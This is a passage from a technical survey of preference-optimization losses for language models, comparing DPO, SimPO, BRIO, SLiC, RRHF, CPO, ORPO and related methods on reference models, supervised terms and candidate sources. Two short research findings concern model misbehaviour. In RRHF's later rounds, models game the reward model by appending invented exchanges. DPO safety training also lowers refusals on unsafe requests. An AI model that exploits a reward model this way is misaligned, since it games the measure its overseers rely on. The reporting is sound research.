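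The best β in the two successful combinations was 1, compared with 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tulu 2 when the SFT model was the reference. With β at 1, a pair's weight falls quickly once the trained model has matched the reference model's lead. The loss therefore mainly trains the model to reproduce the stronger model's preferences between responses, so the reference acts more as a teacher than as an anchor. The trained Mistral model ended up almost level with its reference.

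### SimPO's substitute

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) also removed the reference model, but added length normalization and a fixed margin. RePO later started from this loss. In the paper's notation, the margin γ is not multiplied by β, so the δ used here equals γ/β. The recommended settings put δ between 0.2 and 0.75, so an average token of the chosen response should be roughly 1.2 to 2.1 times as probable as one of the rejected response.

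SimPO's main objection to DPO is that the reward it trains differs from the quantity that guides generation. DPO's implicit reward depends on a reference model, whereas decoding uses no reference model and roughly follows average log-likelihood. After DPO training, the preferred response had the lower average log-likelihood in almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. BRIO had earlier taken its length exponent from beam search for the same reason, to match the training score to the decoding score.

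| Part of the loss | BRIO | RRHF | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Log-likelihood divided by length^α | Log-likelihood divided by length | Log-likelihood | Log-likelihood divided by length |
| Lead required | δ times the difference in rank | None | The reference model's lead | δ |
| Shape | Hinge | Hinge | Logistic | Logistic |
| Outputs compared | 16 | Several | 2 | 2 |
| Supervised term | Yes | Yes | No | No |

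SimPO combines RRHF's score, BRIO's margin between neighbouring candidates, and DPO's logistic function. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that its score is similar to RRHF's. A and B have average log-probabilities of −1.2 and −1.4 per token, so RRHF's ranking loss is already zero. With β = 2 and a margin of δ = 0.5, SimPO still gives the pair a weight of 0.65, because A's lead of 0.2 is smaller than the margin.

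Meng and colleagues compared the methods on four starting models. They fine-tuned two themselves (the "base" rows) and used two existing instruction-tuned models. They tuned each method's settings separately. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Before | RRHF | SLiC-HF | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 8.4% | 11.6% | 10.9% | 15.1% | 21.5% |
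| Mistral 7B, instruct | 17.1% | 25.3% | 24.1% | 26.8% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 6.2% | 12.1% | 12.3% | 18.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 26.0% | 31.3% | 26.9% | 40.3% | 44.7% |

In every case, DPO beats both older reference-free methods, and SimPO beats DPO. The comparison slightly disadvantages RRHF, which was designed for several responses per prompt but had only two here.

Removing the reference model from DPO hurts performance, but normalizing by length more than makes up for the loss. In an ablation on the Mistral base model, removing length normalization from SimPO lowered its score from 21.5% to 11.9% and led to long, repetitive answers. Liu, Liu and Cohan got a similar score, 12.84%, using plain log-likelihoods with similar models and the same preference data.

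SimPO with length normalization but no margin reached 16.8%, slightly better than DPO. The margin added 4.7 points on this model, but only 1.2 on the instruction-tuned Mistral. RRHF had dropped BRIO's margin without reporting a comparison, and these figures suggest that this hurt its performance. Even without a margin, SimPO was well ahead of RRHF's 11.6%. The remaining differences between the two losses are their shape and RRHF's supervised term, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The shape probably matters, since a hinge without a margin gives no gradient on pairs that the SFT model already orders correctly.

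SimPO does not explicitly limit drift from the SFT model. Meng and colleagues measured its KL divergence from that model and found it reasonably small, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of large models. But they measured it on chosen responses from held-out data, and Tang and colleagues had shown that a model can stay close on such responses while drifting on the ones it generates. Meng and colleagues concede that without regularization SimPO could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate, though they never saw this with proper tuning.

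The practical savings are modest. Training without a reference model took about 20% less time than DPO and used about 10% less memory per GPU. DPO could match that memory use by running the reference model separately, because its log-likelihoods never change, but most implementations don't do this.

### Later comparisons

SimPO's lead over DPO shrinks when the methods are compared under more similar conditions. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compares eight direct preference losses, using supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training for all of them and trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult technical queries, Meng and colleagues had reported 23.4% for SimPO and 15.9% for DPO with the Llama 3 8B base model. With the closely related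 Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues found 21.5% and 19.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. On Reddit summaries, the two methods were nearly tied at 91.6% and 91.2%.

Whether a loss was pairwise or pointwise made more difference. Four of the eight losses are pairwise. They depend only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores, as do the losses of DPO, SimPO and all the calibration methods. The other four are pointwise, and push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down separately, however large the gap already is. With the 8-billion-parameter model, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on Arena-Hard, scoring 19.0% to 21.5% compared with 13.5% to 17.3%. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B, but the results were mixed with a 3-billion-parameter model.

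Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity on raising or lowering all the scores for a prompt together, which doesn't change their order. If they are right, the comparison between outputs, which DPO shares with BRIO and SLiC, matters more than the reference model, which BRIO lacks. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reference model, though, because the losses without one also normalize for length. Gorbatovski and colleagues also limit their conclusions to fixed preference pairs, so the collapse of RRHF's online version is still a reason to keep a KL penalty when the model generates new responses during training.

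They did find one situation in which the reference model seemed to help. They repeated the preference training, starting from SFT models trained on only part of the fine-tuning data. With 1% to 5% of the data, DPO and IPO, the two pairwise losses that use a reference model, did better than the others. With 10%, every method was within about 5% of its full-data score.

This appears to conflict with Meng and colleagues' conjecture that a strict tie to the reference model might do harm when that model is weak. The two are compatible if a reference model helps mainly by setting the margins. A barely trained model's likelihoods are a poor guide to quality, and DPO subtracts them from the score, whereas SimPO starts from them as they are. No experiment has yet distinguished this explanation from the alternatives.

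## The supervised term that DPO left out

BRIO, SLiC, RRHF and SLiC-HF all add a supervised term to their ranking losses, usually ordinary cross-entropy on one good text:

loss = ranking loss − λ · ℓ(good text)

The ranking loss widens the gap between the log-likelihoods of different outputs, while the supervised term raises the log-likelihood of one text regardless of the others. DPO has no supervised term. Within about a year of its publication, several groups had added one back, partly because they had seen DPO make preferred responses less probable.

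### What the earlier methods found

Liu and colleagues kept cross-entropy in BRIO because a model writes one token at a time. A ranking loss depends only on the total for a whole summary, and a model can reach the same total with sensible predictions throughout or with a few absurd ones. Cross-entropy on the target text trains each prediction separately. BRIO's adjustable weight multiplies the ranking loss and leaves cross-entropy at 1, so a weight of 100 amounts to λ = 0.01. On CNN/DailyMail, results improved up to that point and then declined:

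| Weight of the ranking loss | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| 0 (BART) | 44.29 |
| 1 | 46.01 |
| 10 | 47.22 |
| 100 | 47.78 |
| 1000 | 46.83 |

The model trained with the ranking loss alone could no longer generate summaries, so Liu and colleagues used it to pick the best of the summaries another model had written. It scored 47.28 on CNN/DailyMail. The model trained on both losses wrote its own summaries and scored higher. The difference was largest on a New York Times dataset, where the ranking-only model improved on BART by only 0.2 points and the model trained on both losses improved on it by almost 2.

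Zhao and colleagues found a much weaker effect in SLiC. Ranking improved their fine-tuned model by 3.48% with no second term, by 4.06% with cross-entropy and by 4.09% with the KL term, so about 85% of the gain remained without either term. These scores are for summaries the model wrote, so it could still generate text.

Even the remaining 15% is doubtful. It comes to 0.6 percentage points, less than the 0.76 by which SLiC's gain varied across comparisons that used the same loss. The settings may also have favoured cross-entropy. On three of the four datasets, the cross-entropy run's scores are identical to those from the comparison of ranking losses, where Zhao and colleagues had tuned the learning rate and margin with cross-entropy included. The run without a second term apparently used those same settings. On the fourth dataset, RedditTIFU, the run without a second term beat the cross-entropy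 run by 30.73 to 29.96 on ROUGE-1.

They kept the term anyway and gave it substantial weight. In the final models, λ was 1 on five of the eight tasks and 10 on two others.

RRHF and SLiC-HF changed which text the supervised term applies to. Yuan and colleagues used the response with the highest reward, which a model may have written. They tested RRHF without its ranking loss, but not without its supervised term. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao and colleagues tried both the target text and the best of the model's own eight candidates. When the ranker ordered the pairs, the win rates were 86.21% for the target text and 85.51% for the best candidate. When the reward model ordered them, the win rates were 82.42% and 83.52%, respectively.

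Fine-tuning on the best candidates alone had raised the win rate considerably, but using them in SLiC-HF's supervised term did not add that gain to SLiC-HF's own. The term seems to have kept the model from changing too much rather than taught it to write better, though the paper has no run without it. Most of the same group later dropped the term.

### Two apparent disagreements

BRIO worked best with a ranking weight of 100. Following BRIO, Yuan and colleagues tried weights of 10 and 100 in RRHF, and report without giving figures that both did worse than 1 in preliminary runs. Much of this conflict comes from how the two methods scale their scores. On CNN/DailyMail, BRIO divides a log-likelihood by the square of the length, whereas RRHF divides it by the length. For a 60-token output, BRIO's score is therefore 60 times smaller, and its weight of 100 is equivalent to about 1.7 in RRHF. A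 weight of 10 in RRHF is equivalent to 600 in BRIO, which is between BRIO's best setting and one that was too high.

The same arithmetic fails on XSum, where BRIO also used a weight of 100 but divided the log-probability by length to the power 0.6. For 25-token summaries, that weight corresponds to about 360 on RRHF's scale. The best weight presumably also depends on the task, the candidates and the number of pairs in the loss.

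The disagreement between BRIO and SLiC over training on ranking alone is harder to resolve. Their different margins can't fully explain it. On CNN/DailyMail, BRIO's margins required the best of 16 summaries to lead the worst by about 54 nats, if each has 60 tokens, while SLiC's final models needed a lead of only 10 nats. But SimPO's margin can require more than 54 nats on a long answer, and SimPO models write well with no supervised term.

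The purpose of training may also have mattered. BRIO's ranking-only model had to score summaries, so there was no reason to stop training before its writing deteriorated. Liu and colleagues also give no generation score for that model, so it's unclear whether its summaries were poor or nonsensical. No published experiment seems to have separated these possibilities. The later success of SimPO and RePO suggests that something in BRIO's setup caused the failure, rather than ranking losses in general.

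### Both log-likelihoods can fall together

A supervised term could matter because a pairwise loss does not change when both responses become less probable by the same factor. In the running example, the trained model gives A a log-likelihood of −24 and B −14. If both fall by 10 nats, to −34 and −24, A still trails by 10, so SLiC-HF's hinge is still 11. The log-ratios fall from 2 and −1 to −8 and −11, but their difference is still 3, so DPO's loss is still 0.554. Both responses are now about 22,000 times less probable, and the lost probability has gone to other outputs.

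RRHF compares average log-probabilities per token, so the same change affects its scores unequally. A, with 20 tokens, falls to −1.7, and B, with 10, falls to −2.4. A's lead widens from 0.2 to 0.7, so the ranking looks better than before.

A supervised term on A with λ = 1 would add 10 to the loss. BRIO and SLiC instead apply the term to the target text, which protects A only to the extent that making A less probable also makes the target text less probable. RRHF and later work apply it to the best or chosen response.

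It may seem odd that the chosen response could fall at all, since DPO's gradient always includes a push to raise it. The reason is that all outputs share the same parameters. Write g_c and g_r for the gradients of the two log-likelihoods. A small training step on the pair changes the chosen response's log-likelihood by an amount proportional to

‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r

The first part is the direct effect of raising the chosen response's probability. The second is the side effect of lowering the rejected response's probability, and it is large when the two responses depend on the parameters in similar ways. If g_r is twice as long as g_c and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, the change is proportional to 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the chosen response becomes less probable.

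### Evidence from DPO

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Smaug*, using pairs that differ very little. They made each rejected solution by corrupting one intermediate result in a correct solution to a maths problem. Under DPO, the log-likelihood of the correct solutions fell.

They explain this token by token. Before the corrupted figure, the two solutions are identical and their gradients cancel. After it, the same tokens follow slightly different contexts. DPO raises each token's probability after the correct figure and lowers it after the wrong one, but the contexts are so similar that each update affects both almost equally. Suppose the next token has probability 0.9 after the correct figure and 0.8 after the wrong one. The upward push on its score, before scores are converted to probabilities, is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the downward push is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The net push is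 downward because the model already gave the token a higher probability after the correct figure.

Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive or DPOP, subtracts a penalty inside the loss when the chosen response falls below its reference level:

−log σ( β [ h(chosen) − h(rejected) − κ · max(0, −h(chosen)) ] )

Here κ sets the strength of the penalty. For A and B after the 10-nat drop, with β = 0.1 and κ = 5, the loss is 3.72, compared with DPO's 0.554. The penalty is zero as long as the chosen response is at least as probable as it was under the reference model, whereas cross-entropy raises that probability indefinitely.

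A 72-billion-parameter model trained with DPOP became the first open model to average above 80% on a well-known public leaderboard. That result is weak evidence for the loss, because some of the training pairs came from the training sets of benchmarks on the leaderboard. The direct comparisons of DPOP and DPO on the same pairs are more informative.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named the fall "likelihood displacement" and examined where the lost probability goes. In the simplest experiments, a model trained on one prompt with one-word answers, and training it to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". One intuitive explanation is that subtracting the vectors for two similar words removes what they share, here their negative meaning, and leaves a direction that can point towards almost anything.

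A second experiment showed the same effect in safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, on pairs of responses that the model had generated. In many pairs, both responses were refusals. The model's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because much of the probability that the refusals lost went to compliant answers.

They also found a way to identify the responsible pairs. Their CHES score adds up the model's final-layer vectors over each response, giving H_c and H_r, and computes

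H_c · H_r − ‖H_c‖²

This score has the same form as the expression for the gradients, but with the sign reversed and vectors that take much less compute. A high score means that training on the pair is likely to lower the probability of its chosen response. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than adding a supervised term did. So cross-entropy on the chosen response is not always the best fix, even for the problem it seems designed to solve.

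### When a falling likelihood is harmless

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) replied in *From r to Q∗* that some decline is what one should expect. Their argument uses the average log-ratio over outputs that the reference model itself would write:

average of h(y), with y drawn from P_ref = −KL(P_ref ‖ P)

This average is negative whenever the trained model differs from the reference model. If the SFT stage trained on the chosen responses, those responses resemble typical outputs of the reference model, so their log-likelihood should fall on average even when training goes well.

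Chosen responses are usually better than typical outputs, which might seem to protect them. But they can still lose probability to something better. Suppose there are three possible summaries and only the first two appear in a preference pair. With β = 0.1, the exact solution of the RLHF objective is:

| Summary | Reward | Probability under the reference model | Probability under the best model |
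|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Chosen | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Not in the data | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The chosen summary becomes six times less probable, and the model improves greatly. A supervised term on it would get in the way.

The weakness of this reply is that a preference pair gives no information about the third summary. The DPO loss on the pair would be the same if that summary were terrible. Whether the lost probability moves to better or worse outputs depends on how the network generalizes, and Razin and colleagues show that it can generalize badly. A falling chosen likelihood is therefore a reason to check what the model writes, but it doesn't prove that the model got worse.

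### How the term came back

The first prominent return was in machine translation. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, took three translations of each sentence, one by a person, one by GPT-4 and one by their own model, and let automatic quality estimators pick the best and the worst. The CPO loss is

−log σ( β [ ℓ(chosen) − ℓ(rejected) ] ) − ℓ(chosen)

The first term is DPO's loss without the reference model. Liu and colleagues' survey describes the last term as a behaviour-cloning regularizer, which keeps the model imitating the preferred data. The combined loss is very close to SLiC-HF's, with a logistic function in place of the hinge and the chosen response in place of the target text. Training on about 22,000 sentences brought a 13-billion-parameter model to roughly GPT-4's level on standard translation tests.

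*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) starts from the opposite direction. Its observation is that supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses also raises the probability of rejected ones, because the two are usually similar in style and topic. ORPO therefore does ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response and adds a small penalty based on odds. If p is the exponential of a response's average log-probability per token, its odds are p / (1 − p), and the penalty is

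−log σ( log [ odds(chosen) / odds(rejected) ] )

For A and B, p is 0.30 and 0.25, and the penalty is about 0.57. ORPO was designed to merge supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training into one stage without a reference model. Gorbatovski and colleagues later found that a separate SFT stage and an added β improved ORPO by about 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, so merging the stages lowers performance.

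In the paper that introduced SimPO, Meng and colleagues found that CPO and ORPO both scored below plain DPO on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 with all four starting models. Both losses also lack a reference model, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the supervised term.

The clearest evidence for the term comes from mathematics. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B Chat write many solutions to the school-level problems in GSM8K. Solutions with the right final answer became chosen responses, and those with a wrong answer became rejected responses. They trained the model with DPO plus length-normalized cross-entropy on the chosen solution, then generated new solutions and repeated the process.

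| Model | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% |
| DPO alone, first round | 61.8% |
| DPO with the supervised term, first round | 73.1% |
| DPO with the supervised term, fourth round | 81.6% |

In the first round, adding the supervised term almost tripled the gain. The log-likelihood of the chosen solutions fell under DPO alone and rose with the term. The term would be expected to help most in this setting, because a long calculation can fail at any token and the chosen solutions are known to reach the right final answers, so imitating them more does little harm. The result is weaker evidence that the term helps in open-ended chat, where the chosen answer may only be the less bad of two.

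### A theoretical reason for the term

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) derives the supervised term from caution about responses that the data do not cover. Many reward functions fit a finite set of preferences, and they can assign very different rewards to responses outside it. A model optimized against one of them may shift probability to responses that score well under that function without being good.

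The paper instead imagines an adversary. The adversary chooses a reward function that fits the preferences reasonably well but makes the trained model look as poor as possible compared with some baseline set of responses. The model must then do well under that reward. The mathematics turns out to be short, because DPO's formula for the reward is r = βh + β log Z. Under this reward, two quantities matter:

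- The best model's average reward, after the KL penalty, is β log Z, since the penalty removes βh exactly.
- The baseline's average reward is β log Z plus β times its average log-ratio.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves −β times the average log-ratio of the baseline responses. Apart from a constant, this is β times the cross-entropy loss on those responses. The adversary minimizes it together with the preference loss, which gives DPO plus a supervised term. If the chosen responses serve as the baseline, the result matches the loss that Pang and colleagues used, apart from length normalization.

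This gives the term a purpose beyond stabilizing training. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, probability moved to responses that nobody had compared, and the term discourages that shift. It also discourages moving probability to the excellent third summary in the earlier table, because the data can't show that the summary is excellent. The theory also requires the preference data to cover the baseline or comparison policy well enough, and λ must be tuned in practice.

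### Recent practice

Meta soon adopted the term to preserve the format of answers and to stop the chosen responses from losing probability. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes DPO with cross-entropy on the chosen response at λ = 0.2, citing Pang and colleagues. *InternVL3* (2025), on a family of models that process images and text, combines DPO and cross-entropy on the chosen response with a third loss that evaluates each response separately.

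Other recipes use DPO without a supervised term. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, does so with length-normalized log-ratios, and the institute's OLMo 2 models followed the same recipe in 2025. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) gives a good reason to leave the term out in some cases. It trained 8-billion-parameter models on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. The models improved by learning the difference between the two responses. A supervised term would also have trained them to imitate the chosen responses, which on its own could make a stronger model worse.

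Researchers now use the term as a routine precaution. In *RBTACT*, for example, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write peer-review comments on scientific papers. They built 21,822 preference pairs from authors' replies to reviewers, preferring comments that led to revisions over comments that authors merely promised to address or argued against. They added cross-entropy on the chosen comment to the DPO loss, with λ = 0.1, to keep the model on the requested aspect of a paper, such as its experiments or its writing, when the input is about 22,000 tokens long.

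Human experts rated the comments 3.46 out of 5 for how easily authors could act on them, compared with 3.28 after supervised fine-tuning alone. Wu and colleagues don't compare the loss with and without the supervised term, so it isn't known how much the term contributed to this improvement.

The value of λ is also hard to interpret on its own, because its effect depends on β and on whether cross-entropy is summed or averaged over tokens. The RBTACT formula, as printed, uses the sum. If β were 0.1, DPO would push up the chosen response's log-likelihood with a weight of 0.05 at the start of training, and a λ of 0.1 would add a push twice as strong. Many implementations average cross-entropy over tokens instead. With chosen comments of 65 tokens on average, the added push would then be only about 3% of DPO's.

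## Where the candidates come from and how good they are

A model trained with a ranking loss can learn only the distinctions present in its candidates. If every summary of a news story gets the names right, the model won't learn to avoid wrong names by ranking them. The candidates also need to resemble what the model writes, because learning to rank two outputs it would almost never produce may not change its usual output. Researchers call candidates on-policy if they come from the model being trained or from a recent copy of it. BRIO and SLiC used the model's own outputs, while people who train with DPO often use pairs from other models.

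### Candidates from the model itself

Liu and colleagues generated BRIO's candidates with the model they were about to train. No model can rank every possible summary, so they used beam search to find the model's most probable summaries and required it to order only those correctly. An alternative was to make bad examples by rule, for instance by altering the target text. The model's own summaries contain the errors it tends to make, which a rule might not reproduce.

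In SLiC, Zhao and colleagues also used the same training set for fine-tuning and calibration, so the model wrote candidates for documents it had already seen. Those candidates may be closer to the target texts than its summaries of new documents would be. The SLiC paper notes that SummaReRanker, a system in which one model writes summaries and a second chooses among them, did better when the two models were trained on separate halves of the data.

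Generating candidates also takes a lot of computation. CNN/DailyMail has about 287,000 training articles, so 16 candidates for each would come to 4.6 million summaries. Liu and colleagues also trained BRIO on only 100 articles. Averaged over three runs, ROUGE-1 rose from 44.29 to 45.81, which is 44% of the gain from the full dataset. On XSum, 1,000 articles gave 30% of the full gain. A small fraction of the candidates therefore produced a substantial part of the improvement, probably because the model could already summarize and only had to learn which kinds of summaries to prefer.

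### Does the decoding method matter?

Zhao and colleagues trained separate SLiC models on candidates from beam search, diverse beam search and nucleus sampling. The average gains over the fine-tuned model were 3.70% with beam search, 3.51% with nucleus sampling and 3.26% with diverse beam search. The three ROUGE-1 scores were within 0.2 points of one another on each of the four datasets, and nucleus sampling scored highest on RedditTIFU.

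The whole spread is 0.44 percentage points, less than the 0.76 by which SLiC's gain varied across comparisons that used the same loss, so it is not strong evidence for beam search. The results do show that the method works with quite different kinds of candidates. The trained models also generated good summaries with either beam search or nucleus sampling, regardless of which had supplied their candidates, and did slightly better with the one that had.

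Zhao and colleagues point out that systems that generate and then rerank summaries do better with diverse candidates. This is probably because a reranker must pick its final answer from the candidates, so it benefits if at least one is excellent. SLiC, however, uses the candidates only for training, and the trained model then writes a new summary.

The choice of the model that writes the candidates seemed to matter more than the decoding method. Fine-tuning produces a series of saved versions, and Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of picking one. SLiC gained 3.96% when it started from the version with the best ROUGE score, and 4.93% when it started from the version with the lowest perplexity on the target texts. That difference is twice the spread between decoding methods. But the chosen version also supplied the initial parameters for ranking, so either better candidates or a better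 starting point could explain the difference.

Properties of candidates are generally hard to separate because selecting for one usually changes others. *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?* (2023) studied this for long scientific summaries. It built large pools of candidates and used several strategies to select sets with particular properties, once to make summaries more relevant and once to make them more faithful to the source. Selecting summaries from the top of the beam, for example, also gave more relevant ones on average. The paper therefore records all the key properties of every set and reports only trends across its experiments, not causes. It also recommends considering relevance and faithfulness jointly, since they vary together.

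### A second round

Candidates from the original model start to go out of date as soon as training begins. The model comes to make some mistakes only rarely, and the summaries it now scores highest may not be in the training data. Liu and colleagues therefore used the trained BRIO model to generate a new set of candidates and continued training on those.

The second round raised ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail from 47.78 to 48.01, about 7% of the 3.49 points the first round had added. Liu and colleagues tested the result for statistical significance against BART but not against the first round, so the extra 0.23 could be partly chance. Generating with a beam width of 10 instead of 4 raised the first-round model to 47.98 without further training.

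The gain was small, but the second round reached its best result very quickly. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that BRIO could work online, with the current model supplying candidates throughout training. Later rounds brought larger gains in Pang and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, where a program can check final answers.

### RRHF's sampling study

Yuan and colleagues examined a wider range of candidate sources. Their prompts came from a public dialogue dataset with two responses per prompt, one that people chose and one that they rejected. RRHF could train on those two responses, on four new ones from the model, or on all six. A reward model scored the responses and later the trained models.

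They started from three 7-billion-parameter models: LLaMA, which was pretrained but not instruction-tuned; Alpaca, which is LLaMA after instruction tuning; and Alpaca further fine-tuned on the chosen responses in the dataset. In the table, the model's own responses come from diverse beam search. The "average best" column is the average of the highest response score for each prompt.

| Starting model | Reward before RRHF | Responses used | Average reward of responses | Average best | Reward after RRHF |
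|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | Dataset | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca, fine-tuned | −1.46 | Dataset | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | Dataset | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| LLaMA | −1.89 | Dataset and own | −2.18 | −1.27 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca, fine-tuned | −1.46 | Dataset and own | −1.49 | −1.11 | −1.19 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | Dataset and own | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | Own | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |

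The three models all scored −1.31 after training only on the dataset's responses. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models have the same ability and that the quality of the samples determines the result. The score was a large improvement for LLaMA, but Alpaca had scored −1.18 before this training, so the training made it worse.

The trained model's reward followed the reward of the best responses more closely than the average over all responses. LLaMA's own samples were poor, and adding them lowered the overall average from −1.50 to −2.18, but the average for the best responses stayed about the same, and so did the trained model's reward. For Alpaca, adding the dataset's responses to its own lowered the overall average from −1.21 to −1.30 but raised the average for the best responses from −1.02 to −0.95. The trained model's reward improved from −1.08 to −1.02, a small difference given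 that three runs of the same setup varied by 0.04.

The decoding method again had a limited effect. Alpaca scored −1.03 with ordinary beam search, practically the same as with diverse beam search. The paper's discussion calls diverse beam search the best method for Alpaca without online sampling, but random sampling scored higher in its main results, at −0.96.

### A best-of-n learner and its limits

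Yuan and colleagues call RRHF a "best-of-n learner". In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. With n = 4, this raised Alpaca's reward from −1.18 to −0.97 without further training, but the model had to generate four responses for every answer. RRHF's models came close to that reward with a single response, because the sampling and scoring were done before training.

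(The paper's formula for this idea takes the maximum after averaging over prompts. That would describe a model that only matches its best single source of responses. The text and the results fit the other order, in which one takes the best response to each prompt and then averages.)

A best-of-n learner improves slowly as n grows. If the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of 4 independent samples lies about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean on average, the best of 8 about 1.4, and the best of 64 about 2.3. To keep improving, the learner needs new candidates sampled from the improved model.

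Yuan and colleagues tried this for three rounds. The average reward of the best responses in the training data rose from −0.95 to −0.77 and then to −0.65, but the trained model's reward only rose from −1.02 to −0.96 and then to −0.94. The gap between them grew from 0.07 after the first round to 0.29 after the third. Yuan and colleagues attribute the gap to the evaluation, which cut off the invented exchanges that some models added to raise their reward. They report that the final reward stayed close to that of the best examples when this text was included. So in the later rounds, the model kept up with its best-of-n examples largely by learning to exploit the reward model. The second round still brought some real improvement, since people preferred its response to the first round's in 10 of 100 comparisons and called the other 90 ties.

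The pattern doesn't extend to BRIO. On CNN/DailyMail, the best of BART's candidates averaged 53.99 on ROUGE-1, but the model trained on such candidates reached 47.78, only about a third of the way up from BART's 44.29. The difference probably comes from how the candidates are scored. A reward model's score depends only on the prompt and the response, so a model can learn which responses score well. A ROUGE score also depends on one person's reference summary, and a model can't tell from the article alone which of several good summaries will share the most words with that reference.

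### Pairs that other models wrote

A metric or a reward model can score any candidate immediately. Human labels take longer and cost more, so researchers prefer to reuse existing ones, which are usually for other models' outputs. Zhao and colleagues claimed in the SLiC-HF paper that such labels are good enough. They trained their summarizer directly on OpenAI's human comparisons and, in separate runs, on pairs of its own summaries ranked by a trained judge model.

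When trained on OpenAI's comparisons, the model beat the target texts 82.92% of the time and its summaries averaged 41 words. When trained on its own summaries, ordered by the ranker, it won 86.21% of the time and averaged 38 words. But the same ranker computed both win rates, which probably favours the model it helped to train. The advantage disappeared when the reward model ordered the pairs instead. The model's own summaries supplied more than ten times as many pairs as OpenAI's comparisons did.

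The model's behavior during training is better evidence. On OpenAI's pairs, the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. The 82.92% comes from a version that Zhao and colleagues selected with the ranker before the summaries had grown too long. The model converged reliably when trained on its own summaries. Zhao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's summaries were too unlike the model's own, and they recommend direct training mainly for quick experiments.

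Their explanation is plausible. Suppose longer summaries are slightly more likely to win in the human data. Training on that data teaches the model to favour length, but none of the pairs contains the overlong summaries that the model then starts to write, so nothing corrects them. Candidates from the original model have the same weakness in principle, but they at least show what the model writes before this training begins.

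### DPO's recipe

DPO's derivation does not specify where the response pairs should come from. Rafailov and colleagues give a recipe that is on-policy at the start of training. For each prompt, one samples two responses from the reference model, asks people which is better, and trains on the labels. They add that in practice one would rather reuse a public dataset than collect new preferences.

When the SFT model that wrote the responses in a public preference dataset is available, Direct Preference Optimization uses it as the reference model. Otherwise, it fine-tunes a model on the chosen responses and uses that as the reference. This reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the unknown model that wrote the data, although the fine-tuning leaves out the rejected response in each pair.

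RRHF's results suggest that the workaround can lower a model's reward. The fine-tuned Alpaca in the table above had also been trained on the dataset's chosen responses, and its reward fell from −1.18 to −1.46. After RRHF on all six responses, it reached −1.19, while the Alpaca that had skipped the fine-tuning reached −1.02. RRHF is a different loss, so the numbers don't carry over to DPO. But if a model already writes better responses than those in the dataset, fitting it to the dataset first can make it worse.

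### RSO's correction

Liu, Zhao and colleagues argued that the pairs should come from P*, the model that training is supposed to reach. They objected to DPO's reliance on responses from other models and to SLiC-HF's sampling from the SFT model, where training starts.

The paper's statistical argument is partly right. The formula for the probability that one response beats another holds for any two responses, so the source of the pairs would make no difference with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. But a real model can't fit everything, and it fits best where it has data, much as a straight line fitted to a curve is most accurate near the data points. For a language model, accuracy matters most on the responses it will write after training. The paper also claims that DPO is not strictly maximum-likelihood estimation when the pairs come from elsewhere. That seems wrong, because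 DPO models only which response wins, given the pair, and logistic regression doesn't require its inputs to come from any particular distribution either.

Nobody can sample from P* before training has produced it, but rejection sampling can imitate it. One draws a response from the SFT model and keeps it with a probability that depends on its reward:

P(keep y) = exp( (r(x, y) − r_max) / β )

Here r_max is the highest reward available for the prompt. The method always keeps a response with that reward, and keeps others less often as their reward drops. The kept responses follow P*, because each appears in proportion to its SFT probability times exp( r(x, y) / β ). Sampling this way avoids computing the awkward sum Z(x).

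In the earlier example of the dull and the good summary, the SFT model gives the dull one probability 0.9 and the good one 0.1, the good one's reward is higher by 0.2, and β is 0.1. Of 1,000 draws, about 900 are dull, and each stays with probability e⁻², or about 0.135, which leaves about 122. All of the roughly 100 good ones stay. Good summaries then make up about 100 of the remaining 222, or 45%, which is the share that the formula for P* gave.

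Liu, Zhao and colleagues applied this in four steps:

1. The SFT model writes 64 responses to each prompt.
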